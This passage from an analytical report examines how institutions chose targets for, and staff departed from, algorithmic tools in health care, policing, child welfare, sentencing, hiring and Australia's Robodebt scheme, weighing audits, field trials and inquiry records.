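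The practice extended beyond one company. The Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar models. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation would have passed the model, because cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians each lacked some of the knowledge they needed to question it. This is a reasonable guess by outsiders.

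On balance, the evidence makes it more likely that nobody questioned the proxy than that finance staff won a dispute over it. But the audit contains no minutes or emails from the company or its customers, and the scores would look the same if a clinician had objected and lost. There were also grounds for disagreement, because a model of illness would have captured about a quarter less of the hospital's total spending than a model of cost.

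After the researchers shared their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. An experimental target that combined health with cost cut this excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. The researchers then worked with the company, unpaid, to develop a better version. The 84 percent reduction was a test result and doesn't establish that hospitals received the improved model.

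The company, Optum, thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It said the cost model was one of many pieces of information meant to guide selection, the most important being the doctor's expertise. The enrolment figures are a fairly direct answer to this, at least for one hospital. New York's financial regulator began investigating the product, according to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group.

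Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, tested two of its own models for Medicare patients using the audit's definition of bias and found no sign of it. Those models rely on diagnoses, which may help avoid the bias, though the firm was checking its own product. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* now includes the question of whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A hospital that used the checklist would at least have to discuss the choice of target, which seems not to have happened here.

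### Relief for clinicians and higher bills

AI scribes listen to medical visits and draft the doctor's notes. They have no target that the hospital can look up, but their effects show in the notes, doctors' working hours and the bills.

Clinicians mostly want relief from paperwork, and some evidence suggests that AI scribes provide it. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* cites a study of 263 clinicians at six health systems, in which the share reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. Because the study compared the same people before and after, it cannot rule out other causes, and enthusiasm for a new tool may fade after a month. Doctors' impressions of time saved may also be inaccurate. In *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), the vast majority of physicians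 thought they spent less time on notes, but the measured savings were largest for those who had previously spent the most time on them.

Hospitals can make money from scribes in several ways. American doctors bill most office visits at a level that reflects the visit's complexity, and a fuller note can justify a higher level. The Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm, adds that scribes often suggest billing codes that a doctor would have left out, and that doctors who finish their notes sooner can see more patients.

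The best measurement of the effect is *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study of 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted a scribe, across nearly 1.2 million visits. Adopters' output rose by an extra 1.81 relative value units a week, which UCSF puts at 5.8 percent. These units measure the work in each service and help determine what Medicare pays for it. The gain was worth about $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare rates. Insurers did not reject more claims, which is mildly reassuring about the quality of the notes. Adopters also saw 0.8 more patients a week, but *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that the researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from extra care and how much from fuller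 records of the same care.

That distinction determines whether the extra money is fair payment or padding. Trilliant found that visits shifted towards higher billing codes at all six of the health systems it examined after they adopted scribes. Its chief research officer, Allison Oakes, says in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that this may reflect more accurate notes rather than deliberate overbilling. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* reports that one hospital group, Riverside Health, explains its own rise in coding the same way. Busy doctors probably did leave out billable work. However, TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that Blue Health Intelligence, which analyses claims for Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, estimated that more aggressive coding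 practices enabled by AI had added about $2.3 billion to spending.

Billing records cannot settle this argument, because they show which code was billed but not what was said during the visit. An auditor would need to have independent coders bill a sample of visits from recordings, then compare the results with what the hospital charged. Without such a study, the strongest evidence about motive is what people say in sales pitches or in private. University of Minnesota researchers, whose analysis Awesome Capital (2026) summarises, argue that vendors often market scribes as a route to "higher-intensity billing". HLTH (2026), an industry events company, describes a vendor that advertises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician, more than four times the UCSF estimate. The head of a health-technology institute told the Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers agreed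 in private that scribes were raising the intensity of billing.

Even so, there may be little conflict inside the hospital. Doctors have more free time in the evenings, the finance office gets more revenue, and insurers and patients bear most of the cost. Doctors and the finance office would disagree if finance wanted the saved time used for extra appointments. None of the hospitals in a larger study, described in mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*, required doctors to see more patients in return for a scribe. The two groups could also disagree about how readily the software should suggest a higher code. Oakes says that much depends on how the tools "are tuned", and a doctor who signs a note may not know who chose the setting.

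### The mistake Durham most wanted to avoid

Durham's police, by contrast, stated their priority openly. Their Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) advised custody officers, who decide what happens to a suspect after an arrest. It was a random forest of 509 decision trees, each of which voted for one of three forecasts. The suspect would commit a serious offence, such as robbery or a sexual offence, within two years ("high risk"), only less serious offences ("moderate risk"), or none ("low risk"). According to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), one purpose was to find moderate-risk suspects for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution.

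The developers trained the model on about 104,000 custody decisions from 2008 to 2012, using 34 predictors, most of them about a suspect's criminal history. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, then tested it on 14,882 decisions from 2013. Urwin was a senior member of the force's staff, and the model's builder, Geoffrey Barnes, supervised her thesis. These ties are a reason for caution, though she reports several results unfavourable to the tool. The table gives each combination of forecast and outcome as a share of all cases.

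| Forecast | Serious offence followed | Lesser offence followed | No offence followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% |
| Moderate | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% |
| Low | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% |

The forecasts were right in 62.8 percent of cases, down from an estimated 68.5 percent when the developers built the model. Some loss of accuracy is normal with new data, and recorded violence and sexual offences in Durham were also rising at the time. Accuracy fell most for the most important group, people who went on to commit serious offences. The model identified 53 percent of them in the new data, down from 73 percent in the original data.

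The error the force feared most, a serious offence after a low forecast, happened in 108 cases, or about 2 percent of the low forecasts. The claim of 98 percent accuracy is based on that figure and leaves out more than 700 cases in which the model rated a suspect as moderate risk and a serious offence followed.

This caution led to false alarms. The model rated 18.5 percent of cases as high risk, but a serious offence followed in only 11.9 percent of all cases. Two-thirds of its roughly 2,750 high-risk forecasts were wrong. The person committed a serious offence in 931 of these cases, only a lesser offence in about 1,490, and no offence in 332. Overall, the model overstated risk about 2.3 times as often as it understated it.

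Those 1,490 cases show a conflict between two of the force's aims. Checkpoint existed to help people likely to commit only lesser offences, and the model would have rated about a fifth of them as high risk. Fair Trials says that suspects with a high rating could not join the programme. By trying not to miss dangerous offenders, the force therefore kept out some of Checkpoint's most suitable candidates. Nothing in Urwin's account suggests that Checkpoint's staff complained or were consulted.

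Urwin attributes the weighting of errors to "the organisation", without saying who in it took part. A police force has good reason to fear a missed offender more than a false alarm, since the public will blame it for a murder by someone it released but will rarely hear about a person it prosecuted unnecessarily. Suspects are harmed by false alarms and would presumably have chosen a different weighting. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, describe the weighting as a deliberate value judgment that it is worse to release someone dangerous by mistake than to restrict someone harmless. They argue that many false alarms may be acceptable when the result is extra protection for a possible victim of domestic abuse, but not when it is detention before trial. Losing a chance to avoid prosecution falls somewhere between the two.

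The outcome also depended on police decisions, because the model counted arrests. Urwin examined three of the 108 most feared errors in detail. Two of the later arrests, for rape and for sexual offences involving a child, led to no further action, and a court found the third suspect not guilty of arson and grievous bodily harm. The model learned to predict whom the police would arrest, though some of these people may have been guilty. One of its predictors was the number of intelligence reports on a suspect, whatever their quality. Suspects with high forecasts had an average of 71 reports, and those with low forecasts averaged fewer than two.

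### How the custody officers compared

In autumn 2016, custody officers made their own forecasts in 888 cases without seeing the model's. They rated 6 percent of suspects as high risk, compared with 15 percent for the model. The officers agreed with only about one in ten of the model's high-risk ratings. Oswald and colleagues thought officers were uneasy about forecasting either extreme.

Another explanation for part of the gap is that the force had built the model to avoid missing offenders, so a suspect could get a high forecast without being likely to commit a serious offence. The officers were just asked what they thought would happen. Their best guess would seldom be "high", since a serious offence followed in only about one case in eight.

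In a later comparison, which followed suspects from 2016 and 2017 for two years, the model's forecasts were right 53.8 percent of the time and the officers' 52.2 percent (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*). Random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time, so Fair Trials, which campaigns for a ban on such tools, was unfair to say this was no better than flipping a coin. Calling everybody moderate is a tougher baseline, and would have been right in 48 percent of the 2013 cases. Overall accuracy is also a poor test of this model, which was designed to give some of it up. On low forecasts, where the force most wanted to avoid mistakes, the model was right 78.8 percent of the time and the officers 66.5 percent, so the force got some of what it had asked for.

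Durham had assessed about 12,200 people by the time it stopped using the tool. Thompson dates the end of its use to September 2020, not 2021. The force said it stopped because upkeep took too many resources, which is plausible given how far accuracy had fallen on data from just one year later. Urwin had already suggested that the force weigh the cost of regular rebuilding. The force did not say that its view of the error costs had changed.

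### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Draft One, made by the police body camera supplier Axon, turns the audio from an officer's camera into a draft report, which the officer edits, swears to and submits. Police chiefs want officers to spend less time at a desk, and officers want to type less. Prosecutors need an accurate report and a witness who can vouch for it, and courts need to be able to distinguish what the officer remembered from what the software supplied.

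Axon marketed the product mainly as a way to save time. At its launch, a sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, reported an 82 percent cut in the time officers spent writing, according to Police Magazine. The Fort Collins department later told KQED, a California broadcaster, that writing took an average of eight minutes with the software and 23 without, a cut of about 65 percent. Police in Campbell, California, said it had saved their officers about 50 hours in a month.

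None of these figures comes from a controlled trial, and officers may have used the software mostly for easy reports. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties group that opposes such tools, cites customers who told a trade publication that Draft One did worse with long interviews, pursuits, traffic accidents and background noise.

*No Man's Hand* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which one police department gave only some of its officers access to the software. Those officers did not write reports any faster. Matthew Barter, a police lieutenant in Manchester, New Hampshire, who took part in the research, blamed the time officers spent removing irrelevant material, correcting errors and adding facts the software had missed. "It was just easier to type the report themselves," he said, as quoted by Techdirt. Anchorage's police also found no significant time saving in their own three-month trial,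 according to Alaska Public Media's *Anchorage police not moving forward with using AI to write reports* (2024). Both departments decided against using the software.

Axon's spokesperson told Proof News, for *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, that the company's figures reflected the experience of many agencies. Including many agencies does not make up for the lack of a comparison group. The reply still has some merit, because results from a trial in one department may not apply elsewhere, and Axon may have improved the software since 2024.

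Most officers in the randomised trial still believed the software had made them faster. Barter thought this was because it required less thinking, which feels like saving time. The doctors who overestimated how much time their scribes saved them may have had a similar experience. If Barter is right, the officers did get something they valued, but not the time savings their chiefs were paying for. Less thinking is also a doubtful benefit for courts, since a report is supposed to record what the officer saw and understood.

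The evidence on report quality comes mostly from parties with a stake in the results. Axon ran a double-blind comparison of 59 reports written with Draft One and 59 written without it, but limited the sample to reports of 150 to 1,200 words, which would exclude the longest and perhaps the hardest. In a newer study, 92 senior officers assessed 80 reports, including 20 that officers had drafted with the software. The ACLU of Oregon cites this newer study as evidence that the benefits may be illusory.

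### The first draft

In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights advocacy group, investigated Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports. It found that officers copy the generated text into their report, and that the original disappears when they close the window. Afterwards, nobody can tell which sentences the software wrote or, if an officer generated several drafts, whether they differed. The audit log that Axon cites as a safeguard does not preserve the text.

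The EFF is a critic of police technology, which is relevant when weighing its overall verdict, but Axon agrees with it on this point. A company representative told a police audience that Axon does not store the original draft "by design", because the company did not want to create more "disclosure headaches" for its customers and attorneys' offices. Examining the software would have shown only that the draft is not saved, which could have been an oversight or a way to save storage. The company's explanation established that Axon chose this design to benefit its customers and attorneys' offices.

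A saved draft would be useful to a defence lawyer. Suppose the software wrote that a suspect "agreed" to a search because he said "yeah" while listening, and the officer left the sentence in. The lawyer could use the draft to show where the claim came from and question the officer about it. As the EFF points out, the court otherwise has only the officer's recollection of who wrote what. Not saving the draft makes work easier for the police and for prosecutors, who would have to hand it over, but it also makes the evidence harder to test.

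In September 2024, the prosecuting attorney's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told local police chiefs that it would not accept reports written with the help of AI. The office's memo cited an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Officers certify their reports under penalty of perjury, so an error they miss can damage their credibility in later cases. A chief who bought the software to save time could find that the county's prosecutors refused to use the reports. The office did not rule out accepting such reports in future if the products improved.

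Legislators have since begun to settle part of the dispute. In 2025 Utah required police to disclose when they had used generative AI to write a report, and the report's author to certify that they had checked it for accuracy. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further, requiring police to disclose the use of AI, keep the first draft for as long as they keep the official report, and record which officer used the software and what footage it drew on. A vendor that wants to sell to Californian police must therefore make it possible to keep the draft, whatever its other customers would prefer.

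## Field experiments and decision records

An audit can show that a system predicts costs or arrests, but not what happens when people with another goal use it every day. A call screener who overrides a score may be correcting a mistake or stopping the tool from doing what the county bought it to do. The county's files don't distinguish between the two, so researchers have to find out what happened afterwards to the family or, in other settings, to the defendant or the new employee.

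Some researchers compare an institution's decisions before and after it adopted a tool. This gives them tens of thousands of cases but leaves open whether something else that changed at the same time caused any difference. Others run trials that randomly assign who sees the score, much like the police trial of report-writing software. This removes that doubt, but serious harm to a child is so rare that a small trial can easily miss an effect.

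### When the displayed score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County created a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. Between August 2016 and December 2017, some database queries returned zeros for families who did have a record, so call screeners sometimes saw incorrect scores, though these were usually close to the correct ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and checked whether staff had compensated for the errors.

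The tool influenced which referrals staff investigated, although the county still investigated about 45 percent of them. Among cases whose correct score was high enough to require an investigation, staff investigated 71 percent, up from 58 percent before the county introduced the tool.

Yet screeners relied on more than the displayed score. When it was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. If the correct score required an investigation, they were about as likely to investigate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. Investigators never saw the scores, but in the 11 to 15 band they later opened services for more than half of the understated cases they looked into and only 15 percent of the rest, which suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems.

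They were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of the cases that the display marked as requiring an investigation, and 57 percent of those it had marked by mistake. At lower scores, they treated cases with overstated scores much like cases with correct ones. Some of the wrongly marked cases may have deserved an investigation for other reasons, but the need for a supervisor's approval probably also discouraged overrides.

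De-Arteaga and her co-authors think it helped that staff had heard the call and could look up the family's true history in the county's database. Staff had also learned to do the job before the tool existed. Someone who had always worked with a score might not spot a wrong one so easily.

The study shows that discretion limited the damage from a technical fault, but not that staff shared the model's goal, because it uses the correct score as its standard. A screener who considered only the danger that night could produce the same pattern if families in immediate danger also tend to have long records. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that staff who depart from a score may still trust it as a measure of long-term risk.

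### Whether staff or the tool narrowed the racial gap

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the county's decisions with a simulated policy of investigating every case that scored 15 or more, and found a much wider gap between Black and White children under the simulated policy. After the county sent them updated data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper and reported that the main findings held. A GroupLens blog post with the same title as the original paper gives the revised figures.

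| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| Score alone, original data | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool, revised data | 50% | 43% | 7 |
| Score alone, revised data | 68% | 50% | 18 |

The cut-off of 15 produces almost the widest gap of any score from 10 to 20. Cheng and her co-authors chose it because it would have led to about as many investigations as the county carried out. At every cut-off they tried, the simulated gap was wider than the staff's. Staff narrowed the gap partly by discounting high scores they attributed to a family's long contact with public services. Most of them said the narrowing was a side effect of judging each case as a whole.

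The score was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues doubt this is a fair test, because the staff were trying to judge something else. The test is also flawed because the decision affects the outcome. A court is less likely to remove a child whose family nobody has investigated, so dismissing a case can make the dismissal look correct.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares staff decisions before and after the tool arrived, using 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated referrals involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving White children. After it arrived, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points, or nearly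 half, though that estimate is less certain. To allow for other changes over the period, the researchers compared these removals with removals after reports of abuse, which the county must investigate whatever the score.

One team credits staff with reducing the tool's racial disparities, while the other credits the tool with reducing disparities in staff decisions. Both can be right. Suppose a county receives reports about 100 Black families and 100 White families, and the tool would give a high score to 60 of the Black families and 40 of the White families. Before the county adopts the tool, staff investigate 60 percent of the Black families and 50 percent of the White families who would score high. Among those who would score low, they investigate 40 percent of the Black families and 30 percent of the White families. In total, they investigate 52 Black families and 38 White families, a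 gap of 14.

Suppose that once staff can see the scores, they investigate 60 percent of high-scoring families and 40 percent of low-scoring ones, regardless of race. They now investigate 52 Black families and 48 White families, and the gap falls to 4. If the county instead investigated all high-scoring families and no others, the numbers would be 60 and 40, a gap of 20. Showing staff the scores can therefore make their decisions more consistent, while their discretion keeps the racial gap in investigations smaller than the gap in scores.

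Findings on discretion still conflict. Rittenhouse and her co-authors found the largest change among referrals scoring 18 to 20, most of which the county investigates by default. The racial gap in this group fell by 6 points, or about two-thirds, and the default seems to have brought in more high-risk White families in particular. Limiting discretion through Allegheny's default, which can be overridden, narrowed the gap in this group, whereas Cheng's simulation suggests that abolishing discretion would widen the gap overall.

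The econometric evidence has some weaknesses. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply in the year the tool arrived but then widened again, and the improvement lasted only among the highest scores. De-Arteaga and her co-authors, whose data ended in 2017, saw small changes in the same direction but concluded that the tool had not significantly changed disparities. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they also built the tool under contract to the county. They and Rittenhouse dismiss Cheng's comparison as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the score to decide alone. They are right about the county's intentions, but a simulation like Cheng's is a reasonable way to estimate the combined effect of the staff's departures from the score.

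### Missed cases and unnecessary investigations

A smaller racial gap does not by itself mean that children are safer. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed if the county dismissed the report and a child was in foster care within six months. After the county began using the tool, missed cases fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of referrals involving White children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of those involving Black children. The improvement came from high-scoring referrals, as the designers of the default had hoped.

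The drawback was that more investigations of high-scoring families did not lead to foster care, although such investigations became rarer among families with lower scores. Rittenhouse and her co-authors argue that the trade-off was worthwhile, since leaving a child in serious danger is very harmful and a high-risk family may benefit from a visit even if the child stays at home. Parents whose investigations did not lead to foster care might disagree.

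These measures also rely on removal, which some staff rejected as a target. A fairer test needs an outcome that neither the model nor the agency controls, and researchers in Colorado found one in hospital records.

### Two trials in Colorado

Two Colorado counties have tested tools much like Allegheny's, both developed with the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand. These tools also predict removal, but without using the new allegation. In both counties, small teams meet to decide which reports to investigate, and no score required them to investigate.

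In Douglas County, random assignment determined whether a child welfare team could see the risk scores at its meeting. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed recordings of 41 meetings covering 207 referrals. Teams with access looked at the score only after discussing the case and reaching an initial view.

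A high score changed only two decisions. In one, the team had meant to dismiss an allegation of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uneasy about dismissing an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team asked colleagues to add it to an open case. Only some of the 207 referrals came with a score, so the share of scored decisions that changed is somewhat higher than two in 207. Still, the researchers found no significant link between scores and decisions.

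Teams treated scores that matched their view as confirmation and ignored scores in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying it reflected old problems the agency had already looked into. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one caseworker said.

Brayne and Christin found principled resistance among police and court staff, but Eiermann and his co-authors saw none among the caseworkers, who did not seem to regard the tool as a threat to their authority. The caseworkers' criticisms of the tool were often well founded, since it did not have the new allegation, but they never questioned a score that agreed with them. A team that looks for flaws only in the scores it dislikes will not catch the cases in which both it and the tool are wrong.

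The recordings date from soon after the tool's introduction, when some caseworkers admitted they had not read the training materials. The teams also knew that researchers were watching, but not what questions the researchers would ask.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a larger trial in another Colorado county, which it does not name. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. It randomized which households' scores the teams could see, and a household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did so in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

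Grimon and Mills then examined hospital records from across the state. Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer admissions involving an injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the scores had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 percent of the time. They also combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with scores, about a ninth of the difference between children whom the county removed from home and those it did not. The statistical evidence for this difference is slightly stronger than for the difference in injury admissions.

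The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. Seeing the scores did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children, and they investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the scores. The children left alone by teams with scores later had fewer worrying hospital visits than those left alone by teams without them, and investigators found injuries more often in the families that teams with scores chose to investigate.

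The scores may have helped by quickly summarizing a family's history, letting teams concentrate on what the scores left out. In their meeting notes, teams with scores wrote slightly more often about siblings, custody, and how the present situation compared with the past. The benefits were also greatest in cases where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion ran long, which fits this explanation.

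### Why the Colorado results differ

The two studies measured different things, and their designs differed in ways that could matter.

| | Douglas County | The unnamed county |
|---|---|---|
| What chance determined | Whether a team saw scores at its meeting | Whether teams saw a household's scores during the trial |
| When teams saw the score | After reaching an initial view | After hearing the allegation, before settling on a decision |
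| Size | 207 transcribed referrals | 2,832 referrals |
| Main evidence | Transcripts of discussions | Hospital records |
| Main result | Two decisions changed | Injury admissions 21 percent lower |

The two studies agree more about decisions than their headline results suggest, since neither found that teams investigated high-scoring families more often than low-scoring ones. A researcher reading transcripts can see a team reverse its decision after looking at a score, but will find it much harder to see that the score prompted a question about a sibling and that the answer shaped the decision ten minutes later.

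The timing of the score could also explain much of the difference between the two trials. A Douglas County team had partly made up its mind before it saw the score, so a conflicting score was something to argue against. In the unnamed county, the team saw the score while it was still deliberating. Neither trial varied the timing on purpose, so this is a guess, but another county could test it cheaply.

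Douglas County's wider trial could not show whether children there benefited. According to Grimon and Mills, disruption from COVID-19 and the method of random assignment left it too small to detect effects on later outcomes. The trial randomly assigned teams rather than families, so a family reported twice might have its score shown at one meeting but not at the next. Eiermann and colleagues cite a result from the trial suggesting that teams with scores were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases, perhaps because they feared missing one.

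The hospital result could also be partly luck. Much of it comes from about 20 fewer children having extremely high levels of harm, a comparison Grimon and Mills had not planned in advance. They registered the six kinds of hospital visit beforehand, but not the index that combines them. They also corrected their sample after an earlier draft, removing 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that did not use the tool. These choices are reasonable, and the results hold across a range of checks, but a second trial with the same outcomes would add more confidence than further analysis of this one.

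If the result holds, it is good evidence that staff can benefit from a model even when their goal differs from its prediction target. The trial detected no effect on removals, the outcome the tool predicts, but it was too small to rule one out. A county that judged the tool only by its effect on removals might have concluded that it had no effect at all.

The trial also allows a direct check on overrides. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when it could. Grimon and Mills conclude that requiring investigations for high scores would have added little. In Allegheny, by contrast, the default seems to have caught cases that staff would otherwise have missed. Overrides may be safer when a team discusses them than when a screener and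 a supervisor decide. The difference in outcomes, hospital visits in one county and removals in the other, may also explain part of the contrast.

### Judges and young defendants

People who depart from a score can also defeat an institution's purpose in introducing it, even when they are not making a mistake. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, describes such a case in criminal sentencing in Virginia. The state gave judges a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, partly to keep lower-risk people out of prison. In response, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

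Age was part of the reason. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raises the score considerably. But judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, in line with a long-standing view that young people are less to blame for what they do. The score measured danger to the public, while the judges were also deciding what punishment a person deserved.

A researcher who looked only at later offences would count this leniency as a failure to predict. Stevenson and Doleac warn that earlier studies may have overestimated judges' errors for this reason. Still, the state could not get the full benefit of a score while judges declined to act on one of its most important inputs.

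People can also depart from a score in a consistent way for reasons few would defend, such as race. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges more often overrode a low or moderate risk rating when the defendant was Black.

### Managers who hired against the test

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li found overrides that were harder to justify. Their *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) covers 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. After the firms introduced it, new employees stayed about 15 percent longer.

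Managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Employees hired by managers who made more of these exceptions left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If the managers had known something useful that the test did not measure, making more exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li also found that green applicants whom managers passed over at first and hired later stayed longer than the yellow applicants whom managers had preferred.

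The researchers found no sign, in the productivity data they had, that managers were trading length of service for better work. They conclude that many exceptions came from bias or error, though their method cannot fully separate the two, because a manager who misjudges an applicant and one who knowingly favours a friend would both hire someone who leaves early. The second manager has a different goal from the firm's, and the firm would not accept it.

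### How to tell a different goal from a mistake

A study could separate these explanations by asking staff for a forecast as well as a decision. Suppose a judge reads the file of a 19-year-old before seeing the score and estimates a 60 percent chance of reoffending. If the score implies the same risk and the judge still imposes a short sentence, the judge must be giving weight to something other than risk. If the judge instead estimates 20 percent, and defendants given that estimate reoffend 60 percent of the time, the judge is making a forecasting error. Durham's police collected such forecasts from custody officers, but did so to compare accuracy rather than to explain decisions.

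Researchers would also need to measure the outcomes staff say they are pursuing. Hoffman, Kahn and Li did this when they checked productivity as well as length of service. For Allegheny's screeners, researchers would measure injuries in the days after a call as well as removals over two years. If staff who override the score do no better on their own goal than those who follow it, that goal does not explain the results.

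Missing outcomes make decisions difficult to compare. A firm never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, and a county cannot know what an investigation would have found in a family it left alone. Random assignment helps because the groups start out alike, so a difference in later harm must come from the decisions or from chance. When a trial is impossible, researchers can compare staff who receive similar cases but override AI recommendations at different rates, provided that nobody steers the difficult cases to particular people.

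Feedback can also help distinguish a mistake from a different goal. If managers learn that the workers they hire as exceptions tend to leave early, and then make fewer exceptions, they were probably mistaken. A judge who already knows that young defendants often reoffend has no reason to change course when told so again. But persistence alone does not make a goal legitimate, since a manager who favours friends may not change either.

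Data cannot settle whether judges should be lenient to young people. Virginia's legislators could tell judges how much weight to give age. They could also remove age from the score, which would make it less accurate but give judges fewer reasons to depart from it.

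## Inquiries, court records and company post-mortems

Field experiments can show that staff departed from a tool's score, but they seldom show who wanted the tool to work as it did or who objected. Emails and drafts from the time can show this, but institutions rarely publish them willingly. Most of those now public came out because an inquiry demanded them or somebody leaked them. A few companies have also published accounts of their own failures.

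### A rule for finding debts

The fullest record concerns Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, reported on it in July 2023 after the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview of its findings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examines the conduct of six people involved and quotes dozens of emails with their dates and times.

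Robodebt was an automated rule, not a trained model, and anyone who knew the rule could have worked out its results by hand. Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. The system divided each total evenly among the fortnights it covered. If the average was more than a person could earn while on full benefit, the system treated them as overpaid unless they went online and showed otherwise.

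Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer gives the tax office only a yearly total, the rule divides her A$26,000 evenly across 26 fortnights. This gives her an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 when she had no work.

Nobody trained the system, so the case is not evidence of how training handles conflicting goals. But officials still had to choose a proxy (average income instead of actual income), decide what would happen to people who did not reply, and design the letters and screens. Institutions that deploy trained models make the same kinds of choices.

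### Two departments and a billion dollars

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and looked for overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments. By 2014 Human Services had found 866,857 mismatches between tax and benefit records over three years. Its officers could investigate only about 20,000 a year, because they had to check each file, contact the person and often ask employers for fortnightly pay figures. The compliance branch began planning an online process that would skip most of this work.

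As early as July 2014, one of the department's lawyers questioned the accuracy of the debts and suggested telling people they might owe a debt without naming an amount. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote that this "would appear to defeat the purpose".

Social Services had stronger objections but was slow to voice them. Two of its officials later testified that when they heard the idea in October 2014, one found it laughable and the other wanted to swear. Neither told Human Services. On 7 November a policy official in their department advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, could produce wrong debts and could not be defended in court. On 18 December a departmental lawyer added, in a single sentence, that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed either piece of advice to Human Services before Christmas.

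Meanwhile, Human Services was estimating the savings. On 12 November Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for business integrity, wrote that they would "likely approach $1b" over four years. In December his colleagues calculated that averaging increased debts by about 13 percent. They also drafted a proposal that included a checklist, on which someone had ticked that the legal risk had been assessed and that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that anyone had consulted the department's lawyers about the proposal.

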